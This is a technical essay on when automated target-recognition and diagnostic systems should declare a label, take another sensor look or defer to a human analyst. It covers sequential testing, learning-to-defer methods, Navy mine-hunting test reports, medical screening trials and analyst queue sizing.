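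The thresholds follow from the error rates that the designer will accept. If α is the share of friendly objects that the system may call hostile, and β is the share of hostile objects that it may call friendly, then

A = (1 − β) / α

B = β / (1 − α)

Every series of readings that ends in "hostile" is at least A times as probable from a hostile object as from a friendly one. Adding up the probabilities of all such series shows that 1 − β, the share of hostile objects labeled correctly, is at least A times α, the share of friendly objects labeled hostile. Wald treated this as an equality. The product of the likelihood ratios usually overshoots the threshold a little, so the real error rates tend to be slightly lower than planned.

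Suppose that a sensor reports "hostile" for 80 percent of hostile objects and 20 percent of friendly ones. A "hostile" report has a likelihood ratio of 4, and a "friendly" report has a ratio of 1/4. With even prior odds, one "hostile" report gives a posterior of 0.80, two give 0.94 and three give 0.985. If the thresholds are A = 64 and B = 1/64, the system can declare after three reports that agree. A "friendly" report cancels a "hostile" one, so the system continues until one kind leads by three. It mislabels 1 in 65 objects of each class, or about 1.5 percent.

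In this example, 52 percent of objects need only three looks, and the average is 4.8. A system that took a fixed number of looks at every object and followed the majority would need eleven to get the error rate that low. About one object in nine is still undecided after seven looks. A real system needs a limit on looks, and objects that reach it are natural candidates for deferral.

Wald's thresholds control the error rate within each true class, so the probability that a label is correct still depends on the prior. If only one object in ten is hostile, a lead of three gives a posterior of 0.88 instead of 0.985, and the system needs a lead of five to reach 0.985 again.

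### Looks that share their errors

The system may multiply likelihood ratios from successive looks only if their errors are independent given the object's true identity. Two radar images taken a second apart from the same angle will usually show the same turret behind the same branch. If the second image always repeats the first, its likelihood ratio given the first is 1, and the posterior stays at 0.80 no matter how many images the system collects. Software that multiplies anyway will compute 0.94 after the second image and 0.985 after the third, and declare a label that is wrong 20 percent of the time.

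Most pairs of looks fall between these extremes. Suppose each new look has a 50 percent chance of repeating the previous report and otherwise errs independently. After one "hostile" report, the next look also reports "hostile" with probability 0.9 if the object is hostile and 0.6 if it is friendly. The second report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, instead of the 4 it would have if the looks were independent.

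| "Hostile" reports in a row | Posterior, independent looks | Posterior, half of looks repeat | Posterior, all looks repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

A second look that contradicts the first counts as much as an independent look, because a look that merely repeats the last one cannot contradict it. A "friendly" report after a "hostile" one therefore still has a likelihood ratio of 1/4. Software that ignores correlation makes its mistakes when the looks agree, which is also when it declares.

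A tester can measure the problem by taking several looks at each vehicle and counting how often the second label is wrong when the first was wrong. In this example, the rate would be 20 percent for independent looks, 60 percent for the middle column and 100 percent for the last. Both looks have to show the same vehicle in the same place, since an image of a different T-72 would hide any error caused by the first one's camouflage or surroundings.

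### What another look is worth

At any point the system can declare, defer or look again. Let p be the posterior of the most probable class and c the cost of a deferral, in units of one wrong label, as in Chow's rule. Without another look, the cheaper choice costs the smaller of 1 − p and c. Another look costs k and changes the posterior to p′, which depends on the reading. The look is worth taking if

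k < min(1 − p, c) − E[min(1 − p′, c)]

where E is the average over the possible readings.

Suppose the system's label has a probability p = 0.80 of being correct, and deferring to a person carries a loss of c = 0.15, where a wrong label counts as 1. Declaring has an expected loss of 0.20, so the system would defer. An independent second look has a 68 percent chance of agreeing with the first, which raises the posterior to 0.94 and lowers the expected loss of declaring to 0.06. It has a 32 percent chance of disagreeing, which lowers the posterior to 0.50, and the system then defers at a loss of 0.15. The average loss is 0.088, so the second look is justified if taking it adds a loss of less than 0.062. If the looks are moderately correlated, so that half of them repeat the previous result, this limit falls by about nine-tenths, to 0.006.

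The term k covers the harm from delay, exposure, fuel use and taking the sensor away from other work. If a second pass carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the aircraft, and the commander counts that loss as equal to 20 wrong labels, exposure adds 0.02 to k. Another 0.01 for time and fuel and 0.01 for the sensor's lost work bring k to 0.04. At that value, the independent look is worth taking but the half-repeating look is not. Delay is the hardest part to estimate because it does more harm as a threat approaches.

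The formula considers one look at a time and can stop too early. At a posterior of 0.50, a single look can raise the posterior only to 0.80, and the system would then defer anyway, so the formula gives the look a value of zero. Two looks agree 68 percent of the time, and when they do, the posterior reaches 0.94, so the pair has a value of 0.062. Designers can avoid this by starting from the last permitted look and working backward, finding the best choice at every posterior the system might reach.

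The same calculation can rank sensors. A different kind of sensor is often more useful than another look with the same one because it tends to fail for different reasons. For example, Ralston's three added sources made a "hostile" declaration possible in traffic that was 99 percent friendly.

### Simulated and measured looks

Besides Laine's optimization of sensors and thresholds, the Air Force Institute of Technology produced a direct test of how much repeated looks add, Thompson's *Verification of a Decision Level Fusion Algorithm Using a Proven ATR System* (2006). Thompson examined a method from the company MCA that combines only the labels from each look. For each label, the method looks up how often each vehicle type received that label in past tests. It multiplies those rates across looks, assuming independent errors and equal priors, and picks the type with the highest posterior. Aircraft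 need to exchange only labels, which takes far less bandwidth than images.

In Thompson's scenario, two fighters each took a radar look from 50 kilometers, turned apart, and took another from 30 kilometers. The recognizer's list had four vehicle types, and a 2S1 howitzer and an M978 fuel truck represented vehicles not on the list. Thompson first simulated the recognizer by drawing labels at random from estimated performance tables. He then repeated the scenario over 100 random test sets, using measured radar images and a recognizer already in use on surveillance aircraft.

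The simulation overestimated performance by nearly 10 percent across all targets. On the measured images, four looks still made the declared labels about 26 percent more reliable than a single look. The share of vehicles identified correctly rose by almost 18 percent from the first look to the fourth, but ended below the share achieved with a single look from 30 kilometers. Thompson attributed this to the method, which favors reliable labels over the number of vehicles identified. For a crew that mainly wants to identify more vehicles, one closer look may be better than several distant ones.

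Fusion helped most with the unlisted vehicles. In side views at the shallower radar angle, the recognizer labeled 96 percent of their images "BTR-70", a troop carrier, and rejected fewer than 2 percent. Across all views, fusion raised the share of unlisted vehicles the system caught from 5 to 55 percent. The tables recorded how often the howitzer and the truck were labeled "BTR-70", so the method gave that label little weight. A different unlisted vehicle might receive other labels, and the tables would then help less.

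Thompson attributed the gap between simulation and measurement mainly to the simulated recognizer, which used one error rate for a wide range of viewing angles. The largest difference was in the reliability of the first look, before any fusion, and the gap narrowed with further looks. Correlation between looks, which the simulation left out by drawing each label independently, should have widened the gap with every look.

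Thompson could not learn much about correlation between looks from his data. He took the distant images from collections made in 1998 and 2000 and the close ones from 1995 and 1996. He also grouped different vehicles of the same type together, so four looks at "one" T-72 could show several tanks. In combat, all four would show the same tank, with the same mud and netting. Thompson considered a change of more than 10 degrees in viewing angle enough to guarantee independence, but the netting would still be on the tank at the new angle.

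### Leap's confidence threshold

Leap (2008), in *A Confidence Paradigm for Classification Systems*, asked how much confidence an operator should place in a single label. He converted each posterior into a confidence value with a quadratic curve, fitted so that the operator's average confidence matched the developer's confidence in the system as a whole. The system could then declare labels at random in proportion to their confidence, so that a label with a confidence of 0.6 is declared 60 percent of the time. Leap expected most users to dislike "rolling the dice" and proposed a confidence threshold instead. The user picks the threshold that best balances confidence against the non-declaration rate.

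Leap applied the method to two radar channels that differ in polarization, the orientation of the radar wave, using one, two, five and ten looks. He also compared an "and" rule, which declares a vehicle out of library only if both channels flag it, with an "or" rule, which needs only one flag. Suppose each channel flags 70 percent of unlisted vehicles and 10 percent of listed ones. If their errors are independent, the "and" rule catches 49 percent of unlisted vehicles and wrongly rejects 1 percent of listed ones, while the "or" rule catches 91 percent and wrongly rejects 19 percent. If the channels always agree, both rules give 70 and 10 percent, so the second channel adds nothing.

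The two channels are probably not independent, because both view the same vehicle from the same angle. Leap tabulated the correlations among the measurements in his three non-radar data sets, two medical and one simulated. He listed a better treatment of multiple looks in the radar data as future work.

### Repeated passes in Navy mine-hunting

The US Navy ran into the drawbacks of extra looks when it tried to hunt mines from the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship that was supposed to stay outside the minefield. An unmanned craft towed the AN/AQS-20A sonar, and an MH-60S helicopter carried the Airborne Laser Mine Detection System to find mines near the surface. Both sensors had to meet a limit on false classification density. *Remote Minehunting System (RMS)*, a fiscal 2013 report by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), defines this as the number of harmless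 objects wrongly classified as mine-like per unit of area searched.

DOT&E's *MH-60S* for fiscal 2013 found that the helicopter's mine-detecting laser exceeded its limit on false classifications, missed the required search rate, and did not detect enough mines at the required depths. To reduce false classifications, the Navy devised tactics in which the helicopter made several passes and tried to find each contact again. These tactics lowered the sustained area coverage rate, a main measure of the ship's value in mine warfare. By 2015, according to DOT&E's *MH-60S* for that fiscal year, the new tactic had brought false classifications within the limit in favorable conditions, but search and identification took longer. In other conditions, false contacts could still halt the hunt until conditions improved. Neither report gives figures for the limit or the loss in search rate.

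Revisiting false contacts can greatly reduce the area searched. Suppose a helicopter searches 10 square kilometers an hour and needs six minutes to revisit a contact. With one false contact per 10 square kilometers, it covers about 9 square kilometers an hour. With one per square kilometer, it covers 5, the same as if it had flown the whole area twice.

Repeated passes help reject false contacts that move, because a moored mine will be in the same place next time and a fish probably will not. They do not help against a lost buoy, which looks the same on every pass. They can also reduce detections. If each of two passes independently finds 80 percent of the mines and the crew keeps only contacts that appear on both, it keeps 64 percent of the mines. DOT&E does not describe the Navy's exact rule, but the laser's detection rate left little room for such losses. DOT&E warned that when a system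 finds fewer mines than the planning software assumes, the commander will probably underestimate the remaining risk to ships.

The sonar also exceeded its false-classification limit, in two of three search modes in the fiscal 2013 report and in all modes in DOT&E's *Remote Minehunting System (RMS)* for fiscal 2014. But the Navy was considering extra passes for other reasons, to cover the full depth of the water and to determine the positions of moored mines that operators had mistaken for objects on the bottom. DOT&E expected extra passes for either purpose to make the ship miss its area clearance requirement.

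The search-rate requirement for the sonar system did not reflect much of the burden of false contacts, because it set no limit on false alarms and left out the time operators needed to assess contacts and take follow-up action. In trials in 2015, minehunting with the sonar ran at less than 10 percent of the planned pace, but DOT&E's *Remote Minehunting System (RMS)* for that fiscal year attributes this mainly to breakdowns, so the figure does not measure how much false contacts slowed minehunting.

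The Navy went ahead with the laser although DOT&E had judged in June 2016 that the helicopter equipped with it would not be effective in combat (*MH-60S*, fiscal 2016). In Defense One's *Navy laser mine detection now operational* (2017), a spokesman credited the system's speed and wide swath with "a high area coverage rate". Speed and swath determine the rate for a single pass, but the Navy's remedy for false contacts had been to fly more than one, which lowers the overall rate.

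### Choosing between a look and an analyst

Another look is better than asking a person when the system abstained because of its view of the target and the next view will be different. An aircraft already circling the area can easily change the angle, and Turnbaugh's radar system declared more labels with ten looks than with one. Extra looks also make sense when analysts are busy, since a longer wait for an analyst raises c.

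Asking a person is better when another look would probably repeat the last one, as with a vehicle under a net, or when the missing evidence is not in the image at all. For example, an analyst may know that an aid convoy is due on the road being imaged, and this knowledge has its own likelihood ratio, independent of the radar's errors. An analyst who sees only the recognizer's image faces the same obstructions and may add little more than a repeated look would. Novelty rejections should also go to a person once a second view has ruled out an unusual viewing angle as the cause.

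In the Navy's mine-hunting procedure, operators judged which sonar contacts in the water were persistent and passed those to another system for identification, according to DOT&E's *Remote Minehunting System (RMS)* for fiscal 2016. A 2015 briefing published by the defense industry association NDIA called for detection and identification in a single pass, which would avoid the return trip.

When time is short, the system can request another sensor look and send the current image to an analyst at the same time. Suppose an aircraft needs three minutes to reach a new angle and an analyst needs one minute per image. Sending the first image while the aircraft turns adds no delay, and if the analyst recognizes the vehicle, the crew can cancel the pass. If the analyst can't, the second image arrives two minutes later. Doing both at once uses a minute of the analyst's time on a case that the second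 look might have settled alone.

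## Training a system to defer to analysts

Chow's rule assigns the same cost c to every deferral, however hard the image is for the analyst. Learning to defer replaces this fixed cost with an estimate of how likely the analyst is to classify the image correctly, based on the analyst's past decisions. The system sends an image to the analyst only when the analyst is more likely to be right than the recognizer.

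Suppose a system defers to an analyst when the recognizer's confidence is below 0.75. On image A, the recognizer has a 70 percent chance of being right and the analyst 60 percent. On image B, the recognizer has an 80 percent chance and the analyst 95 percent. The system defers A and declares B, so each image gets its label from the less accurate of the two. The better rule declares A and defers B. The table applies four rules to 200 images, half like A and half like B.

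| Rule | Images deferred | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Declare everything | 0 | 150 |
| Threshold of 0.75 | 100 (like A) | 140 |
| Defer everything | 200 | 155 |
| Defer when the analyst is more likely to be right | 100 (like B) | 165 |

No other threshold fixes this, because any threshold high enough to defer B also defers A.

### The objective and the best rule

The aim is to minimize the error rate of the recognizer and the analyst together:

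L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) · 1(h(x) ≠ y) + r(x) · 1(m ≠ y)]

Here x is the sensor data, y is the true class, h(x) is the recognizer's label and m is the analyst's label. The deferral rule r(x) is 1 when the system defers and 0 when it declares. The expression 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

As with Chow's rule, the designer can minimize the error image by image. The recognizer should pick the class with the highest posterior, and the system should defer when

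P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x)

The left side is the probability that the analyst is right, given the system's input. The analyst may have information that the system lacks, but the system needs only the rate at which analysts are right on images with similar sensor data.

If each deferral also has a fixed cost c for the analyst's time, the system should defer only when the analyst's advantage exceeds c, as *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) explains. With c = 0.1, the system still defers image B, where the analyst's advantage is 0.15, but with c = 0.2 it defers neither image. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) shows that if analysts can take only a fixed share of the images, the best rule is to send them the images where their advantage is largest.

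When some errors are worse than others, the system should compare expected losses instead of error rates, which can change whether it defers. Suppose that the recognizer would declare image B "friendly", and that missing a threat has a loss of 1 and firing on a friend a loss of 9. The recognizer's 20 percent chance of error is a chance of missing a threat, so its expected loss is 0.20. If the analyst's 5 percent chance of error is a chance of calling a friend hostile, the analyst's expected loss is 0.45. The system should then declare the image friendly instead of deferring, even though the analyst is more often right.

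### The first trained rule

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the term "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly*. They proved that ordinary abstention is the special case of learning to defer in which the person has the same loss on every example. Their network outputs a prediction and a probability π of passing the case to the person. Training minimizes a weighted average of the model's loss, with weight 1 − π, and the person's loss, with weight π.

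They tested the method on court records, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, and on health records, predicting a measure of illness. Decisions by real people were hard to obtain, so they simulated the person with a second network that received extra information. In one experiment they flipped 30 percent of the simulated person's answers for one group, younger defendants or male patients. The simulated person was then less accurate overall than the model, but the best combined systems beat both. The trained rule deferred more cases from the group on which the simulated person was reliable. A rule based only on the model's score could not have adapted, because the score does not show which group a case belongs to.

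The method can fail when the two losses are on different scales. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, extended it to CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the system learned never to defer. A large network can nearly memorize its training images, so its training loss falls toward zero while the person's error rate stays the same. If the network's loss falls to 0.01 and the analyst's error rate is 0.05, training favors the network on every image, even if the network misclassifies 10 percent of new images.

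### Treating deferral as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag's solution adds "defer" to the list of classes. A recognizer with ten vehicle types then applies softmax to eleven raw scores instead of ten. The training loss for each image is

−log p(y) − 1(m = y) · log p(defer)

The first term rewards the network for a high score on the true class. The second rewards a high score on "defer", but only for images the analyst labeled correctly. The system defers when "defer" has the highest score.

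With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimizing this loss gives the best rule, a property called consistency. If q is the probability that the analyst is right, the loss is lowest when each class's score is its posterior divided by 1 + q and the score for "defer" is q / (1 + q). For image A, the top class scores 0.70 / 1.60 = 0.44 and "defer" scores 0.60 / 1.60 = 0.38, so the system declares. For image B, the scores are 0.41 and 0.49, so it defers.

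Mozannar and Sontag compared joint training with training two separate models, one to recognize the object and one to predict whether the person will be right, and following whichever is more confident. On CIFAR-10, they simulated people who labeled some classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. Joint training was about one percentage point more accurate on average. With only 2,000 training images and a simulated person who knew five of the ten classes, joint training was 70.1 percent accurate, against 62.3 percent for the separate models. Target recognition usually has small training sets, so the second comparison is more relevant.

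Joint training also lets a small recognizer specialize. Suppose a drone can carry only a simple network, and analysts are excellent on vehicles in towns but poor on vehicles in forests. A network trained on everything may do badly in both places, while one trained alongside the analysts can concentrate on forests. In simulations of this kind, Mozannar and Sontag's method beat the two separate models by 6.4 points on average, but only after they changed the loss so that the classifier ignored examples the person got right. With the consistent version of the loss, the method only matched the separate models.

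A recognizer trained this way is risky in the field. If jamming cuts the link to the analyst, the drone must rely on a network that never learned to recognize vehicles in towns.

A second weakness appears when the designer adds a cost c for each deferral. In Mozannar and Sontag's general loss, each option's weight is the difference between its cost and the highest cost for that image. Suppose the recognizer has ten classes, c is 0.1, and the analyst mislabeled the image. Deferral then costs 1.1, so the true class has a weight of 1.1 and each of the nine wrong classes has a weight of 0.1. The network learns to give the true class a score of only 0.55. With 40 classes, the score falls to 0.22. The true class still has the highest score in theory, but its lead is small, and a network trained on limited data can easily get the order wrong. *When More Experts Hurt* credits Narasimhan and colleagues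 with identifying this problem, called underfitting. They proposed setting the deferral rule after training the classifier.

### Estimating whether the analyst will be right

Mozannar and Sontag's scores are hard to interpret because the estimated probability that the analyst is right, p(defer) / (1 − p(defer)), exceeds 1 whenever the score for "defer" is above one half. In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) trained a system with this method on CIFAR-10, using a simulated person who was right 75 percent of the time on five classes and 20 percent of the time on the others. The estimated probability was above 1 on 39.4 percent of the test images.

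A designer could cap these values at 1, but the display would then show a commander a 100% chance that the analyst is right. The decision to defer can still be correct, because it depends only on which score is highest. However, a system needs the actual probability that the analyst is right if it weighs fratricide against missed threats or has to choose the 50 most useful images for a busy analyst.

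Verma and Nalisnick replaced the single softmax with separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each class and one that predicts whether the analyst will be right. Training raises the analyst classifier's score, g, when the analyst was right and lowers it when the analyst was wrong. The estimated probability that the analyst will be right is 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), which always lies between 0 and 1. They proved that this loss is consistent. In the CIFAR-10 test, the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy was 3.0 percent, compared with 7.6 percent for the softmax version with its values capped at 1.

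Another test of the method used about 10,000 images of skin lesions. A second network, with access to the patient's age, sex and other details, stood in for the doctor and was right 74 percent of the time. The one-vs-all estimates of the doctor's error were again much more accurate.

The separate classifiers' class scores no longer add up to 1, so the system can estimate the probability of its top class but not of every class. Ralston's thresholds require probabilities for both "friend" and "hostile", which would have to come from another source. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-vs-all classifiers may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are rare, as is normal for military targets.

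### Adding a rule to a finished recognizer

A program office may be unable to retrain a recognizer that a contractor built and the military has already tested, but it can still fit a post-hoc deferral rule on top of the existing recognizer. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that, with one analyst and all errors weighted equally, fitting this rule reduces to ordinary binary classification. If the recognizer and the analyst are both right or both wrong about an image, it does not matter which one decides. The designer can therefore train the rule to predict which one is right, using only images where exactly one of them was.

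Suppose a unit has records of 1,000 images. The recognizer labeled 880 correctly and the analyst 900.

| | Analyst right | Analyst wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizer right | 810 | 70 |
| Recognizer wrong | 90 | 30 |

Only 160 of the 1,000 images help to train the deferral rule. A perfect rule would get 970 right, because the system and the analyst both got the other 30 wrong. If missile launchers make up 2 percent of the images and the same proportions hold for them, only three or four launcher images help to train the rule.

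The images used to fit a post-hoc deferral rule must be ones that the recognizer did not see in training. Otherwise the recognizer will look more accurate than it is, and the rule will defer too little. The contractor must also refit the rule after every software update that changes which images the recognizer gets wrong. A post-hoc rule cannot make the recognizer specialize in images that analysts find hard, but the recognizer keeps its full ability when no analyst is available.

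### Recording what analysts decide

All these methods need the sensor data, the analyst's label and the true identity of the object for each image. Militaries have many images and analyst reports, but they seldom know the true identity of a vehicle in enemy territory. If the analyst's own label were used as the truth, the analyst would be right in every record, and the rule would learn to defer every image.

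Records from a system with a threshold have a different gap, because the system never sends analysts the images it declares. If it declares everything above 0.75, its records cannot show that analysts get images like B right 95 percent of the time. The unit can fill this gap by sending analysts a random sample of the images that the system would otherwise declare. If the system declares 800 images a day, a 2 percent sample gives 16 a day and 1,000 in about nine weeks.

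Analysts should label these images before they see the recognizer's answer. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025), a study of liver scans, notes that showing AI results directly can bias radiologists without their noticing. Labels made after seeing the recognizer's answer would measure the combined accuracy of the analyst and the recognizer, but the rule depends on the analyst's unaided accuracy.

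Mozannar and Sontag tested what happens when a person has labeled only some of the images. They used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty crowd-worker labels for each of 10,000 images, and simulated an average worker by drawing from those labels. They trained a model on half of these images to predict when the worker would be wrong, then used its predictions to fill in the missing records of the worker's errors for 50,000 other images.

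The combined system was right on 96.3 percent of new images, compared with 95.1 percent for the two separate models and 95.2 percent for the simulated worker alone. However, it deferred 48 percent of the images, compared with 21 percent for the separate models. For every 1,000 images, it deferred 278 more and got 12 more labels right, or about 23 extra deferrals per additional correct label. An intelligence unit with few analysts might well choose the separate models despite their lower accuracy.

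### Few examples and unfamiliar analysts

A deferral rule trained on one analyst's decisions may not suit the next analyst on shift. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen trained one system for a group of people in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025). Each person labels a small set of images whose correct labels are known, and a network condenses the results into a list of numbers describing that person's strengths. A second network uses the list to predict which other images the person would label correctly. These predictions supply most of the training data for the deferral rule. When a new person joins, the system needs only a similar set of 50 labeled images from them.

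The system was tested with ten simulated people, five of whom were not used in training. With 100 labels per person, it classified 89 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 76 percent for the classifier alone and 82 percent for the person alone. On a set of 43 types of road sign, with 86 labels per person, it reached 93 percent, compared with 75 percent for the classifier and 87 percent for the person.

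Learning what each person could recognize was much easier with simulated people than it would be with real ones. Each simulated person labeled a fixed set of classes perfectly and got every other class wrong, so one example of each class was enough to describe that person completely. A real analyst might identify T-72s correctly 90 percent of the time. If the analyst gets 45 of 50 test images right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 96 percent. That range is too wide to decide whether to defer an image that the recognizer has an 85 percent chance of getting right. Ramgolam and his colleagues say that the method needs a clean starting set, in which a person is consistently right or consistently wrong about each kind of image.

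In their tests with weak experts, where the simulated person knew only two of the ten classes, all four versions of the system did worse than the classifier alone, by between 0.9 and 12.3 points. The best possible rule can never do worse than the classifier, because a rule that always declares would match it. A trained rule can do worse, so a buyer should compare it with the recognizer alone, separately for each analyst if possible.

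People's accuracy also changes over time. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) update their estimate of a person's accuracy using that person's recent record, but they have not validated the method with working clinicians.

### Evidence from medicine

The most thorough tests of deferral come from medicine. CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and Google Research, adds a deferral rule to an existing diagnostic model. It learns from past records at which of the model's confidence scores clinicians did better than the model, and defers to clinicians at those scores. On a large set of British mammograms, it produced 25 percent fewer false positives than the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan and another opinion settles disagreements. It did so without missing more cancers, and it cut the clinicians' workload by 66 percent.

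The researchers obtained these results by replaying old records, so no clinician changed a decision because of CoDoC. Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as "hypothetical". In a test on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5 to 15 percent for three of five commercial AI products. For the other two, the researchers found that no deferral rule could have helped significantly. Before paying for a learned rule, a buyer can make a similar check with a table like the one for the 1,000 images above, because deferral cannot improve accuracy if the recognizer and the analyst fail on the same images.

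In the liver study, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at early disease, which is the kind of difference that makes deferral useful. A decision model chose between the radiologist and the model for each patient. This reduced the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 74 to 92 percent, and the system remained accurate on two outside sets of patients.

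The strongest field evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammography screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest scores, and one read the rest. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan. Screening with AI needed 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers. The final results, published in 2026, counted cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, many of which screening had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI support was not worse.

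MASAI is weaker evidence for learning to defer than for AI support in general. A radiologist read every scan, so the software never declared a result alone. The software also used a fixed cutoff on the risk score and was not trained on the radiologists' mistakes. The trial shows that software can direct human attention well in routine practice, but it did not test whether a learned rule does this better than a threshold.

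### Using the method on an adversary's vehicles

No published trial appears to have tested a learned deferral rule with military image analysts. The experiments by Madras, Mozannar, Verma, Ramgolam and their co-authors used court and health records, photographs, tweets and medical images, and nearly all their human experts were simulated.

The mathematics of deferral applies to any kind of image, and so does the finding that people and software often fail on different cases. The accuracy figures from medical studies do not apply to military images. A biopsy or later scan usually shows whether a patient had cancer, but a unit may never learn what it saw on a distant road. Radiologists also have hours or days to read a mammogram, while an analyst may have only a minute to read an image.

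Unlike a tumor in a medical scan, an enemy can change its appearance in response to a deferral rule. Suppose analysts did badly on vehicles under netting in the training records, so the system learned to classify those itself. An enemy who notices can put decoys under netting, where no analyst will look. Sending analysts a random sample of the images the system classifies itself would give the unit a chance to catch this.

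Unfamiliar vehicles are also a problem because the records contain no analyst decisions about them. A network that gives a combine harvester a high score for "tank" may also estimate the analyst's accuracy as if the harvester were a tank, and then declare it a tank instead of deferring. The novelty test should therefore run first, so that the learned rule handles only images that pass it.

Combining a recognizer with an analyst can also widen the difference in error rates between groups. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged as offensive than other tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 for a simulated moderator, but 45 for the two together when the system deferred by comparing separate confidence scores. This can happen if the system defers most of the cases it would get wrong in one group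 but not in the other. An air defense system could have the same problem with military and civilian aircraft, so testers need to measure the civilian error rate of the recognizer and analyst together.

A test range could provide the first military evidence, because the testers know what every vehicle is. Analysts would label every image without seeing the recognizer's answer. The testers would train the deferral rule on images of some vehicles and test it on others, then compare it with a plain threshold that defers the same number of images.

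## Analyst capacity and the queue of deferred cases

Every deferral takes up an analyst's time, so the abstention rate largely determines how many analysts a unit needs. Suppose a recognizer makes 1,200 detections an hour, labels 90 percent of them, and sends the other 120 to analysts. At two minutes each, these cases require 240 minutes of work an hour. Five analysts have 300 minutes available, so their utilization (the share of available time that arriving cases take up) is 80 percent.

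If the declaration rate falls to 85 percent, 180 cases arrive each hour. The five analysts can finish 150, so the backlog grows by 30 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 240 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait 96 minutes. A sixth analyst would raise capacity to exactly 180, with no slack. The unit needs seven analysts to bring utilization down to 86 percent, or eight for 75 percent.

Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and analysts take leave and fall ill. Five analysts on duty therefore require a roster of about 25, and eight require about 40.

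### Waiting times near full utilization

Analysts who are busy 80 percent of the time still keep some cases waiting, because cases do not arrive at even intervals. The Danish engineer Agner Erlang derived the standard formula in 1917 for telephone exchanges. If n analysts share one queue, each case takes s minutes on average and utilization is ρ, the average wait is

W = P · s / (n · (1 − ρ))

where P is the probability that all n analysts are busy when a case arrives. Let a = nρ, the average number of busy analysts. Then

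P = A / (A + Σ aᵏ / k!), with A = (aⁿ / n!) / (1 − ρ)

and the sum runs from k = 0 to n − 1. The formula assumes that cases arrive independently, that handling times vary widely around their average, and that analysts take the oldest case first. In the example, a is 4, P is 0.55 and the average wait is 1.1 minutes.

| Declaration rate | Deferred cases per hour | Utilization | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
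| 93.75% | 75 | 50% | 6 seconds |
| 90% | 120 | 80% | 1.1 minutes |
| 88.75% | 135 | 90% | 3 minutes |
| 88.1% | 142.5 | 95% | 7 minutes |
| 87.75% | 147 | 98% | 19 minutes |
| 85% | 180 | 120% | grows without limit |

The wait rises steeply because 1 − ρ is in the denominator. Lowering the declaration rate from 90 to 87.75 percent multiplies the average wait by 17. These figures are long-run averages, and a short trial would underestimate them because at 98 percent utilization an empty queue takes days to build up to its average length.

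Detections also tend to come in groups, because one image can show a whole column of vehicles. If the same 120 cases an hour arrive in groups of ten, the average wait rises from 1.1 minutes to 9.3, although utilization is still 80 percent. If 60 extra cases arrive at once, they take two hours to clear, because the analysts finish 2.5 cases a minute while two new ones arrive. At 50 percent utilization, they would take 48 minutes.

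Dividing the queue among specialists also lengthens the wait. At 80 percent utilization, cases wait eight minutes on average when each analyst has a private queue, compared with 1.1 minutes when five analysts share one queue. A learned rule that sends every case to the most suitable analyst may therefore improve accuracy but add several minutes to the wait.

### What to do when the queue is full

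When 180 cases an hour arrive and analysts can handle 150, the unit can drop the excess, let it wait, handle the most important cases first, or lower the threshold so that the recognizer labels more objects itself. The table uses assumed error rates of 5 percent for the recognizer on the 1,020 objects it declares, 20 percent that it would have on the 60 least doubtful cases it withholds, and 10 percent for analysts.

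| Response | Declared by the recognizer | Selective risk | Correct labels per hour | The excess cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 1,020 | 5.0% | 1,104 | 30 an hour get no label |
| Delay | 1,020 | 5.0% | 1,104, increasingly late | The backlog grows by 30 an hour |
| Rank by stakes | 1,020 | 5.0% | 1,104 | The 30 lowest-ranked get no label |
| Lower the threshold | 1,080 | 5.8% | 1,125 | None |

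Of the four responses, only lowering the threshold raises selective risk, because the other three leave the recognizer's declarations unchanged. If a program reported only selective risk, its reports would therefore not show that 30 objects an hour were going unlabeled. Lowering the threshold also gives the most correct labels and brings the analysts back to 80 percent utilization.

Counting the analysts' mistakes, lowering the threshold produces nine more wrong labels an hour than dropping cases does, but leaves 30 fewer objects an hour unlabeled. It is the better choice if a wrong label does less than about 3.3 times the harm of a missing one. That may well be true of "truck" but not of "hostile", so a unit could lower the threshold only for labels whose errors do little harm.

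A label that arrives after 96 minutes can still be useful for a parked vehicle, but it is nearly useless for a moving launcher, which will have left the recorded position. When the backlog is permanent, reviewing the oldest cases first makes every label late, so it can be better to review the newest first and abandon the rest.

Ranking deferred cases by stakes works best if each case's score is the analyst's advantage in accuracy over the model, as in learning to defer, multiplied by the harm an error would do. When the queue is constantly overloaded, the lowest-ranked cases never reach an analyst, so someone should check a sample of them for types of object that the ranking undervalues.

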